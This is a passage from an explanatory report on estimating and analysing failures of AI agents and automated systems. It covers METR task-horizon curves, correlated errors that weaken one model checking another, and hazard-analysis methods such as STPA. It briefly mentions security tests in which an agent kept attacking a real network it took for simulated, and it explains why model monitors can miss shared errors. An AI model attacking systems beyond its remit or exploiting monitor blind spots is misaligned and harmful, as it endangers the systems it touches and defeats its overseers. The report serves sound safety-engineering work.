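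The formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25 rather than the 0.32 the formula predicts, but noise in the data could explain the difference. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate implies they would complete only 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

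Later agents fit the formula less well. In an analysis by METR (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A constant rate implies an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR estimated about 70 minutes. Part of this discrepancy arises because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve METR fits to the results. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours, or about 0.23 of the 50% horizon, which is still below the ratio a constant rate implies.

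Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking a person anywhere from two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. If the failure rate per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would instead be as risky as fifteen two-minute tasks in a row.

In February 2026 Ord accepted that a constant rate was probably wrong. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted a formula with one more number, *k*:

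success = 0.5^((*t* / T₅₀)^*k*)

With *k* = 1 this is the old formula, and with a lower *k* the failure rate declines as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The difference is modest near the 50% horizon but very large where a safety engineer needs the estimate. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the two versions give:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant rate | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
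|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

METR's curve fits the data about as well as Ord's new formula, but Ord notes that their estimates of the task length at which the success rate is 99% can differ by a factor of 20. He therefore calls these lengths "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them, because estimating them would require many more short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the choice of curve.

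### Does the failure rate really decline during a task?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't establish whether an agent's failure rate declines during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. A declining rate would be good news because it would suggest that an agent that gets through the first hour is unlikely to fail later.

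In an invented example, the agent's chance of success halves every ten minutes on half the tasks and every 1,000 minutes on the other half. The failure rate is constant within each task. Overall, the agent completes 75% of ten-minute tasks, 62% of 20-minute tasks and 55% of 30-minute tasks. It seems to fail in 25% of attempts in the first ten minutes, 17% of the remaining attempts in the next ten and 11% of those left in the ten after that. The apparent failure rate falls because a growing share of the remaining attempts are on easy tasks.

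Repeated runs can distinguish between the two explanations. With a constant rate, two runs of a 10-minute task involve as much risk as one run of a 20-minute task, so the agent should pass both 10-minute runs as often as it passes the 20-minute task, which is 62% of the time in the example. If the rate declined within tasks, the agent would pass both runs less often.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model for which the rate clearly declined. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, comparing runs from different batches suggested that the rate rises during a task, as it would if errors compounded. In the newer data, nine of the ten leading models showed a rise in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with people. The method also assumes that runs are independent once the difficulty of the task is taken into account.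 And a rising rate might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. To settle this, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

An engineer can use a measured success rate for tasks of the length tested, but has little basis for extrapolating from it to much higher reliability.

### Does reliability improve as fast as accuracy?

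An average success rate leaves out much of what matters for safety. An agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks is easier to guard against than one that fails a different 10% every day. Rabanser and colleagues drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to devise 12 measures of such differences, in four groups.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. The score for results on each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all or none of them, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

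Robustness compares the success rate under altered conditions with the normal rate. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random. These tests resemble an analysis of performance shaping factors, but the scores aren't multipliers for an error probability. If success falls from 99% to 97%, the agent keeps 98% of its successes, but the error rate, which is the figure used in an event tree, triples from 1% to 3%.

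Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It includes calibration, which means that the agent succeeds as often as its confidence implies, and discrimination, which means that it is more confident about its successes than about its failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so a supervisor couldn't use its confidence to decide which results to check.

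Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity)

The researchers kept this score out of the overall average, because a good average could hide rare but severe failures.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web and handle files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Over that period, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

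The measures improved unevenly. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation. Consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools and altered data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

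The consistency results need careful reading because the score partly depends on ability. A model that fails a task every time scores 1, and if its successor succeeds in half the runs, the score drops to 0. Some of the lack of progress may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks they used to fail. The customer service results also rest on only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations. Still, engineers can't assume that a more accurate model will be more reliable in every respect, so they have to measure the aspect of reliability that matters for the job. If people review uncertain cases, for example, discrimination matters more than another percentage point of accuracy.

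### Do different programs fail independently?

Engineers have long hoped to get high reliability by combining several imperfect programs, on the assumption that the programs fail independently.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. Some cases were harder to program correctly, and people working separately made mistakes in the same places.

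Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

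Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, gave the same wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed. An organisation that buys its checker from another supplier may therefore find that the checker shares more errors with the system it checks than expected, especially if it buys the best model available.

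The models in that study are now old, but a newer test had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote still fails when most of the models choose the same wrong answer.

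*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Even if each model had independently missed 60% of the questions, the chance of all 37 missing any given question would have been about 1 in 160 million. Wrong answer keys may account for some of the 160, but that would also be a shared problem that adding models could not fix.

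Correlated errors also affect measured error rates, since developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it sometimes marked their correct answers wrong. Error rates from such a judge need checking against human-verified answers.

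### One model checks another

To see the effect of correlation, suppose model A answers 10,000 four-option questions and gets 1,000 wrong. Model B, which is equally accurate, answers the same questions without seeing A's answers, and any difference between their answers raises an alarm. A wrong answer goes undetected only if both models choose it.

If the errors are independent, B is wrong on a tenth of A's 1,000 errors, or 100 questions. It picks the same wrong option as A on a third of these, so 33 errors get through. If the two models choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the rate Kim and colleagues measured, 60 errors get through.

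This second figure is still too optimistic. The 60% applies only to questions that both models miss, and doesn't show how many there are. B will probably err more often than usual where A has erred, because some questions are hard for both. Suppose both models miss the same 500 hard questions and each makes its other 500 errors independently among the remaining 9,500. They then both miss about 526 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, about 316 errors go undetected.

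If B is an identical copy of A and always repeats its answers, all 1,000 get through.

| Assumption | Questions both get wrong | Errors that get through | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 100 | 33 | 1,867 |
| Same wrong option in 60% of shared errors | 100 | 60 | 1,840 |
| The same, with 500 questions that both miss | 526 | 316 | 1,158 |
| Identical copies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Only the 60% was measured, and the other figures are invented to show how the calculation works. A human colleague who misses one error in ten, as in the THERP example, would let 100 errors through. With 60% agreement, model B does better than this colleague only if it errs on fewer than one in six of A's errors. The last column shows that the worst checker raises no alarms, so a lack of alarms is poor evidence of safety.

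Real copies vary somewhat, because their output has a random element. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each mixed task, it fails half of all runs, and a second run fails on 83% of the tasks that the first run failed. If the runs were independent, that figure would be 50%, and THERP's formula for high dependence would give only 75%. Fewer than 83% of errors may get through, because a second run that fails in a different way may still raise an alarm. But the figure fits the earlier invented example, in which a second run was a weak check.

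The example with 500 hard questions follows the approach of Cheng and colleagues, who trace dependence between human errors to its causes. If Z is a condition that affects both A and B, such as the difficulty of the question, then

P(B fails | A fails) = Σ P(B fails | Z) × P(Z | A fails)

where the sum covers every possible state of Z. Only 5% of the questions are hard in the example, but they account for half of A's errors and raise B's chance of failing on A's errors from 10% to about 53%.

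A first failure can also change the conditions for the second, for agents as well as crews. If one agent writes a false entry into a database, a second agent that relies on it may repeat the error, even if it runs on a completely different model. To catch the error, the checker has to go back to the original data.

### Which numbers can engineers reuse?

Event-tree arithmetic works for a machine as well as for a crew. Suppose a learned controller takes over starting the third pump when the main pump and its automatic backup have both failed. In the original example, the crew failed in one case out of 50, and the plant had one accident in 50,000 years. After 150 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the controller fails no more often than the crew. So few trials are enough because the main pump and its backup rarely fail together. A shuttle's decision at a roundabout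 has no such protection, so it needs a much lower error rate and far more testing.

As with a crew, the engineer has to use the controller's failure rate in situations where the backup has failed. If a faulty sensor can disable both the controller and the backup, the controller might fail in one in ten of those situations, although it fails far less often in general. The plant would then have an accident every 10,000 years. The 150 trials therefore have to reproduce the ways the backup fails, including the faulty sensor.

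Upper limits from testing, conditional probabilities and the calculation of shared causes can also be used for machines, since none of them depends on how a person thinks. However, the numerical values for people can't be reused. HEART's factor for inexperience applies to new operators, whereas a new software version may be better or worse than the old one. The one-in-ten miss rate for a colleague's check applies to people with a written procedure, but a copy of the same model might miss nearly all of the model's errors. THERP's fractions for dependence were only a provisional judgement even for people.

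A human error rate is a poor substitute for a missing machine error rate. In one of its alternative curves, METR assumed that an agent fails at least one task in 200, however easy the task, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 times. METR said it had not considered the figure carefully, but the assumption did little harm because METR was only testing how much the choice of curve matters. In a risk assessment, the same assumption would give a machine a failure rate based on human attention.

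Engineers could compile tables of machine error rates, but each entry would have to include the software version, the kind of task, the test conditions and the number of independent trials. It would also need an expiry date, since the next update may change the rate.

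## Which methods can find unsafe machine decisions before an accident?

Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include, so engineers need a systematic way to look for dangerous decisions before counting them. Some have extended methods for human error to machines, while others use methods with no theory of how people err.

### One task analysis for ship and operator

Ships without a crew on board will probably still have operators on shore who monitor them and take control when necessary. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019) introduced a method for analysing collisions in this arrangement, called Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA). The analyst draws an event sequence diagram, which resembles an event tree and includes events that depend on the ship and events that depend on the operator. A Concurrent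 Task Analysis then sets out what the ship and the operator must each do for those events to turn out well.

The task analysis comes directly from the study of human work. UCLA Garrick Institute's *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety* traces it to 1960s methods for examining human performance, and to a model that divides a nuclear plant crew's behaviour in an accident into information, decision and action. H-SIA applies the same division to software, so the analyst can describe the ship's steps and the operator's steps in the same terms.

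*Safety hazard identification of inspection and maintenance operations for Automated Driving Systems* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of the procedure. The analyst gives each agent, human or machine, a main task and divides it into smaller ones. Some of these follow one another, while others, such as monitoring the surroundings, run all the time. A trigger task starts another task, and an interface task supplies something that a different agent needs. The analyst stops dividing when each task involves only one of taking in information, deciding or acting, and every link between tasks is explicit.

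Suppose, for example, that a remote operator can help the shuttle at a roundabout with repainted lanes.

| | Shuttle | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Registers a cyclist and the new lanes | Receives the request and the camera picture |
| Decision | Determines that it cannot work out who has priority | Chooses whether the shuttle should wait or go |
| Action | Stops and requests help | Sends the command |

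The analyst turns each entry into a possible failure and follows its effects into the other column. If the shuttle wrongly decides that it can cope, it never requests help, and none of the operator's three steps begins. Even an alert, well-trained operator could not then prevent the accident, unless watching the shuttle is also part of the job. Separate teams analysing the software and the operator can easily miss this effect.

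*A generic approach to analysing failures in human – system interaction in autonomy* added fault trees to the method. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, whether in the ship, the operator or the interaction between them.

In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) applied H-SIA to milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry that a Norwegian university designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. They assumed that the ferry can avoid one boat on a collision course, but that the operator has to take over when there are two. Their diagram shows the operator's steps from detecting the boats to taking control and steering clear, with separate paths for cases with and without an alarm. The task analysis identified seven basic tasks,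 from watching the screens to moving the joystick. The operator makes an error by omitting a task, doing it badly or doing it too late.

Cheng and colleagues then measured most of these errors in a simulator with 32 people, half licensed navigators and half regular video game players. The time available, either 20 or 60 seconds, had the largest effect on whether they took over successfully. Supervising three ferries in heavy traffic instead of one in light traffic also made a difference, as did the lack of a warning. Waiting 30 minutes for the hazard instead of five mattered only in combination with the available time. The navigators did not do significantly better than the gamers. With the more complex task, the estimated probability of failing to take over in time was 0.31.

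The study covers the ferry's own decision in much less detail, although that decision creates the danger. In the simulated scenario, the ferry detects the first boat 40 metres away and stops to let it pass, which leaves the ferry in the path of the second boat. This fits the definition of a decision error because stopping is unsafe in this situation. But the task analysis covers only the operator and takes the ferry's choice as given. An analyst could have broken that choice down in the same way to find out whether the ferry failed to register the second boat, failed to predict its course, or never compared stopping with other options.

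Correa-Jullian and colleagues do list the machine's tasks in their study of a driverless taxi fleet, including deciding whether the car has to abandon its normal driving plan, for instance after a fault. The car could fail to see that it has to do this because of a broken sensor, a wrong prediction or a passenger's request to stop that the software did not recognise. However, the hazards they derive are all failures by the maintenance centre, such as clearing a car for service without inspecting it correctly. These failures are worth finding, since a car with a badly calibrated sensor may make wrong decisions for weeks. In both cases, though, the method revealed more about the people around the machine than about how the machine decides.

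### SHERPA in intensive care

SHERPA, which lists credible errors for each step of a task, already lets analysts include steps that a machine performs. In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, consultant Dominic Furniss recalls a research project with Mark Sujan that used SHERPA and other methods to explore how AI and automation might fit into intensive care.

The researchers first mapped how the nurses really worked. They found that nurses sometimes gave a drug without a prescription, against hospital rules, when the patient needed it urgently and no doctor was available. The nurses considered this less risky if the nurse was experienced and the patient was already receiving the drug. The researchers thought of a system in which the nurse would record the drug and a doctor would immediately receive a request to approve it. The nurses said this was impossible because managers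 would ban the practice if they learned of it.

A program that enforced the written rule could therefore make a decision error every time it worked as specified, because withholding the drug may be more dangerous than giving it. Tests against the specification would not reveal the problem. The story is one consultant's recollection, but it is a good reason to study how the work is currently done before automating it.

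Furniss also proposes extending SHERPA itself. In his example, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. The three steps become seven when an AI system monitors the reading, recommends a change and carries it out. The analyst then looks for errors by the AI, such as inventing facts, and for failures between person and machine, such as the person trusting a wrong recommendation. Furniss does not give a completed table for such a system or report any test of the extended method.

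Another difficulty is that the extension, like SHERPA, keeps only the errors that someone familiar with the work finds credible. An experienced nurse can judge what a tired colleague might do with an infusion pump, but may not know what a dosing program might do. The analyst could then drop errors that only a machine would make. To avoid this, someone who has tested the program could judge its errors, and the nurse could judge those of the staff.

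### Crossing the real situation with the robot's belief

Osborne and colleagues doubted that methods for human error would work on autonomous systems, so they built Decision Safety Analysis from safety engineering methods. They considered HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to every part of a design. A version for robots applies the guide words to diagrams of what the robot does. Osborne and colleagues thought this approach was exhaustive but unfocused, because it produces much analysis of deviations that do no harm.

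Their own method concentrates on the points where the robot has to choose. For the university's delivery robots, the five steps went as follows.

1. The analysts list the features of the surroundings that matter to the decision, such as a blind corner on the route or an object in the robot's path.
2. They mark each decision on a diagram of the task and list the robot's options. The robot can continue at the same speed, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait.
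3. They combine every option with the real state of the surroundings and with the robot's belief, meaning what its internal model contains.
4. They work out the result of each combination and describe the hazardous ones in a fixed form that gives the task, the surroundings and the decision.
5. They look for ways to prevent the hazardous results. At this stage they do use HAZOP, but only on the parts of the diagram that could contribute to a hazardous decision.

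For a robot approaching a blind corner with an object in its path, the combinations look like this:

| Blind corner present? | Robot's belief | Same speed | Slower | Another route | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Correct | Safe but inefficient |
| Yes | No | Hazardous | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but based on an error | Safe but inefficient |
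| No | Yes | Safe, but based on an error | Safe, but based on an error | Safe, but based on an error | Sudden stop may be unsafe |
| No | No | Correct | Safe, but a planning fault | Not listed | Not listed |

The four results marked "based on an error" are the most instructive. In the second row, the robot takes another route without having registered the corner, so it avoids the danger by luck. In the third row, a robot that wrongly registers a corner and continues at the same speed has two faults that cancel out, because its belief is wrong and its choice ignores that belief. If the robot also ignores a real corner, it will cause the collision in the first row. (Stopping at a corner that the robot has not registered is lucky too, although the York table calls it only inefficient.)

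A tester who counted only collisions would record all of these as successes. The table is therefore a reason for engineers to log the robot's internal model during tests and to investigate mismatches that did no harm.

The analysts derived six safety requirements from this table. For instance, the robot has to slow to 0.25 metres per second near a blind corner, and the building's control system has to enforce a lower speed there. That system only covers permanent corners. A bag beside a desk can create a temporary one, so the robot also has to detect when its depth camera's view is shorter than usual at that spot.

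Another requirement is that the robot must not falsely detect blind corners. No test can rule this out for a learned detector, so someone still has to decide what rate of false detections is acceptable.

The method produced 32 safety requirements for the whole delivery task, 29 for the robots and three for the building's control system. For comparison, Osborne and colleagues carried out a full HAZOP of the same task, which was very time-consuming and ran to 834 lines but produced no further requirements for the robots.

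This is good evidence that the shorter method saves work, but not that it finds every hazard. Both analyses used the same diagrams, so both would have missed anything the diagrams left out. Osborne and colleagues point out that their method depends on a complete description of the operating domain. They tested it on only one system, in a building they could control, and make no claim about how well it would work elsewhere.

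The size of the table is a problem in more complicated places. With *k* features that are either present or absent, and four options, the number of combinations is

2ᵏ real states × 2ᵏ beliefs × 4 options = 4ᵏ⁺¹

One feature gives 16 combinations, three give 256 and five give 4,096. A roundabout has more than five relevant features, and some of them, such as a cyclist's speed, are not simply present or absent. The analyst has to choose which features to combine, and a poor choice could leave out the dangerous case.

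The method also needs a belief that the analyst can describe. This is straightforward if a robot stores corners on a map, but much harder if a single neural network turns images directly into steering. An AI agent has too many options to list, but an analyst could still examine a few dangerous decisions chosen in advance, such as deleting data or attacking a computer. In Anthropic's security tests, one combination to examine would have been that the network is real, the agent treats it as simulated, and the attack continues. That combination is easier to think of now than it was before the incidents.

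### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that starts with how a system is controlled rather than with errors. It is based on the American engineer Nancy Leveson's 2004 proposal that accidents in complex systems often result from inadequate control and can happen without a broken part. She and John Thomas later developed the method. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains its four steps and adapts them to AI.

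For the shuttle, an analyst would first name the losses to avoid, such as an injured cyclist, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the shuttle crossing the cyclist's path. The analyst would then diagram who or what controls what. The bus company instructs the remote operator, the operator can command the driving program, and the program controls the motor and brakes. Feedback flows the other way. Each controller has a way of choosing its commands and a model of what it controls, and either can be wrong.

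The analyst then examines how each command could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists the four standard possibilities: a controller fails to give the command, gives it when it causes a hazard, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong duration. For example, the command to enter the roundabout is unsafe if a cyclist is coming, if the program gives it after the gap has closed, or if the program withdraws it so early that the shuttle stops halfway across.

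The halfway stop shows why the fourth possibility is useful. An analyst using Decision Safety Analysis with only "enter" and "wait" as options could overlook the stop, because the shuttle enters and then waits.

The analyst looks for causes only in the last step. The program's model might not contain the cyclist, the program might choose gaps badly, or the remote operator might have sent the command after looking at a delayed camera picture. These steps are the same whether the controller is a person or a program, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether a machine can have a slip or a lapse.

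*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an unsafe command can occur even when every component works properly. In the Trondheim scenario, for example, the ferry detects the first boat and stops for it as designed while the second boat keeps its course, and the combination of the two creates the danger. According to the paper, errors of timing and duration are likely to be especially hard to control because AI can act much faster than its human supervisors.

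Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems. One predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies, another learns to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third generates pictures from text for artists planning videos. The researchers found that the method needed few changes. They widened the list of losses to include things like privacy, comfort and diversity, and wrote up their version as a guideline called PHASE.

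To draw the diagrams, the analysts had to establish who was in charge. Doctors control how the infection warning is used if they are free to ignore it, but the program constrains their decisions if the hospital obliges them to use it. That obligation changes the hazards even though the software is the same, because a false alarm that a doctor could have ignored may now lead to an unnecessary test.

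The analysis also covered the people who develop a system. The data team for the infection warning could include measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. The program would then look accurate in tests but would probably help little before a doctor suspects anything, which is when the hospital needs it. Another common problem was missing feedback between the people who create a dataset and the people who later train a model on it. A method that starts from a single wrong decision could easily miss both problems.

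STPA is less informative about the learned model itself. Developers choose the model's structure and training data, but they don't directly control what it learns and sometimes don't understand it. The analyst can record that the insulin program might order too large a dose, and can require a separate limit on the pump, but engineers have to test the program to find out which patients are at risk.

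The evidence for PHASE is also limited. One researcher carried out the three analyses, her co-authors reviewed them, and four people tried an early draft of the guideline. Rismani and colleagues did not test whether independent analysts would find the same hazards, and agreement between analysts was a weak point of HFACS.

Later studies have extended the method to more general AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines the hazard that safeguards do not match what a deployed model can do. It derives the requirement that the system detect such a mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This requirement is sensible, but the mismatch may be hard to detect, especially if a model's abilities grow faster than the tests for them.

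*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a safety-analysis tool that relies on a language model. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report issued with unresolved errors. Most of the hazards concern the software around the model, so switching to a better model would not remove them.

### From error probabilities to unsafe commands

Some specialists in human reliability now want to use STPA for human operators as well. Shin and Kim (2026) argued at a workshop in March that nuclear analysts should move from estimating error probabilities to identifying unsafe control actions. Their example is a reactor with an emergency cooling system that starts automatically eight hours after the reactor shuts down. During those hours, an operator can block the automatic start or remove the block.

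Shin and Kim think that estimating the probability of failing to perform a predefined action worked well when operators handled the equipment themselves. Now that operators increasingly supervise automation, an unnecessary or badly timed intervention matters too. In their reactor, the operator can cause harm in four ways:

| Operator's choice | Cooling needed | Cooling not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the automatic start | Possible core damage | Correct |
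| Does not block it | Correct | Lost coolant and a long shutdown |
| Releases an existing block | Correct | Lost coolant and a long shutdown |
| Does not release it | Possible core damage | Correct |

Shin and Kim then list what the operator needs to know to choose correctly, such as the state of the plant, the time remaining and the criteria for blocking. They also include pressure from an authority that could discipline the operator. An operator who fears blame for a costly shutdown has a reason to block the cooling, and an analyst who considered only the controls and the procedure might miss that reason.

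They exaggerate the contrast with older methods somewhat, since analysts using ATHEANA already looked for circumstances in which a competent crew would do the wrong thing. But they are right that requiring a number on every branch of an event tree discourages analysts from adding unsafe actions they cannot quantify. STPA, by contrast, lists four unsafe actions without showing whether one is a thousand times more likely than the others, so a regulator cannot use the list alone to decide whether a new design is safer.

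Engineers can combine the two approaches more easily when a program makes the decision than when a human crew does. They can simulate the situation described by "blocks the cooling when it is needed" many times, and use the results to set an upper limit on the error rate for the event tree.

### When a person shares the decision

In many systems a program recommends an action and a person accepts or rejects it, so human reliability analysis still has an obvious role. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) lists three difficulties in using it in such systems.

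One problem is where to put the AI in the calculation. Existing methods use fixed lists of task types and conditions, none designed for a program that gives advice. Skogstad and colleagues suggest treating the AI as part of the human-machine interface, as a source of complexity, or as something that requires training. If people come to treat such a program more like a colleague, an analyst could include it under teamwork. However, the multipliers for these factors come from other kinds of equipment, and a program that keeps learning could make the analysis obsolete.

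Placing the program among the conditions also leaves out its own errors. A better calculation would separate them:

P(wrong action) = P(wrong advice) × P(operator follows it) + P(right advice) × P(operator errs anyway)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program's advice is wrong in one case out of 100 and operators follow wrong advice 60% of the time. When the advice is right, they still act wrongly in one case out of 200. The probability of a wrong action is then 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.011. If operators come to trust the program and follow 95% of its wrong advice, the probability rises to about 0.014, even though the program's advice is no less accurate.

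This drift is part of the second difficulty, that AI changes the human role. As a system improves, operators intervene less often, lose practice and become less likely to notice its errors. The organisation may still rely on a person to make decisions that the program makes in practice. Skogstad and colleagues think analysts could easily be too optimistic about how well someone who rarely acts would perform when suddenly required to take control. The Trondheim experiment does not show how serious this problem is, because its longest wait was 30 minutes and a real operator might wait for months.

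Automation can also add work at a bad moment. Skogstad and colleagues cite the pilot Chesley Sullenberger, who explained that a late runway change now requires the crew to reset several systems, whereas a skilled pilot could once have worked it out faster alone.

The third difficulty is that some effects are indirect. A new system can change how many people work in a control room, what they need to learn and how others regard their profession. These changes may affect their reliability, but no standard multiplier covers them. Analysts can ask about them in interviews. Skogstad and colleagues also see the arrival of AI as an opportunity to develop methods that simulate how people's work changes over time.

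In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) is more confident about the existing methods, at least for analysing the human operator. Bye works at the Halden project, which also ran the simulator study of nuclear crews. He argues that an operator's role matters more than the technology behind it. An analyst can still use a method that starts from the person when the alarm display or the advice comes from AI. This seems right for identifying the operator's tasks and the information those tasks require. It is less convincing for estimating error probabilities, because two programs with the same role can produce different errors, and operators may find one program's errors much harder to spot.

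Bye relies on confinement and testing for the AI itself. He describes a learned controller in the chemical industry that kept the level in a tank steady where a conventional controller could not be used. Such a program has few inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it for its intended use, and a separate safety system can limit the harm if it fails. Bye notes that AI engineers may be satisfied with 94% correct answers, while nuclear control requires failure rates of around one in a million. Testing alone could conceivably demonstrate such a rate for a tank controller, but not for a language model that helps a crew diagnose varied accidents. The safety case for the language model therefore has to rest on the conventional systems around it.

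Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", that a program could give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. This would be hard to defend in a running plant, but in a training simulator it would show how often operators follow wrong advice, the least certain number in the calculation above.

Shared control needs a different diagram from supervision. According to *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024), earlier versions of STPA that include people put the person at the top of the diagram, which suits someone supervising a machine. But when a driver and a driving system both act on the steering, neither simply commands the other. Their commands could each be safe alone but dangerous together, for instance if both steer away from an obstacle and the car turns too far. An analyst who examined each controller separately would miss this danger.

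### What each method finds and costs

The methods overlap less than their similar tables suggest.

| Method | Finds best | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-SIA | Failures that pass between machine and operator | How the machine reaches a wrong decision, if the analyst stops at "software failure" | A diagram of events and a task analysis for each agent |
| SHERPA with AI steps | Omitted, late or wrong steps, and conflicts with real working practice | Machine errors that experienced staff do not find credible | Observing the work and completing a row for each credible error |
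| Decision Safety Analysis | Mismatches between the real situation and the machine's belief, including lucky results | Features missing from the operating domain, and options nobody listed | Combinations multiply by four with each yes-or-no feature |
| Full HAZOP | Deviations at every point of a diagram | Anything the diagram leaves out | 834 lines for the delivery robots |
| STPA | Unsafe timing, missing feedback, and causes in the organisation | What a learned model has learned, and how often it errs | Many diagrams and long consultation with specialists |

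Only the York comparison with HAZOP comes close to measuring a saving. For STPA, the amount of preparation gives some idea of the work involved. Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams for their three systems, and for the picture generator alone they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* also calls the method labour-intensive. A small company with one delivery robot could reasonably start with Decision Safety Analysis. The operator of a large fleet has more reason to pay for STPA, because a flaw in the operator's procedures would affect every vehicle.

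For the shuttle, the methods would work best together. STPA would cover the company, the remote operator and the software updates, and find commands such as the halfway stop. A Concurrent Task Analysis would then examine the request for help in detail, and Decision Safety Analysis would examine the choice to enter the roundabout. Engineers would turn the hazardous combinations into test cases, which they could run thousands of times.

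The resulting list could be long and still be incomplete. Two methods can also give matching results and both miss hazards if their users started from the same incomplete description, as may have happened with the robots. Osborne and colleagues, Rismani and colleagues, and Shin and Kim showed that their methods identify plausible hazards, but none compared the results with later accidents. For a new kind of machine, that comparison is possible only once enough of them have been in service.

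## Did the analysis of driver error predict how automated vehicles fail?

Driving offers a rare test of human error analysis. Researchers used categories of driver error to forecast how well automated cars would do, and those cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) asked how many American crashes would still happen if cars drove themselves but made the same choices as people. They worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

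### A third of crashes

The researchers used a federal survey of 5,471 crashes from 2005 to 2007 in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing. They read the case files and sorted the drivers' errors into five categories, similar to the York model's stages of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

| Category | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
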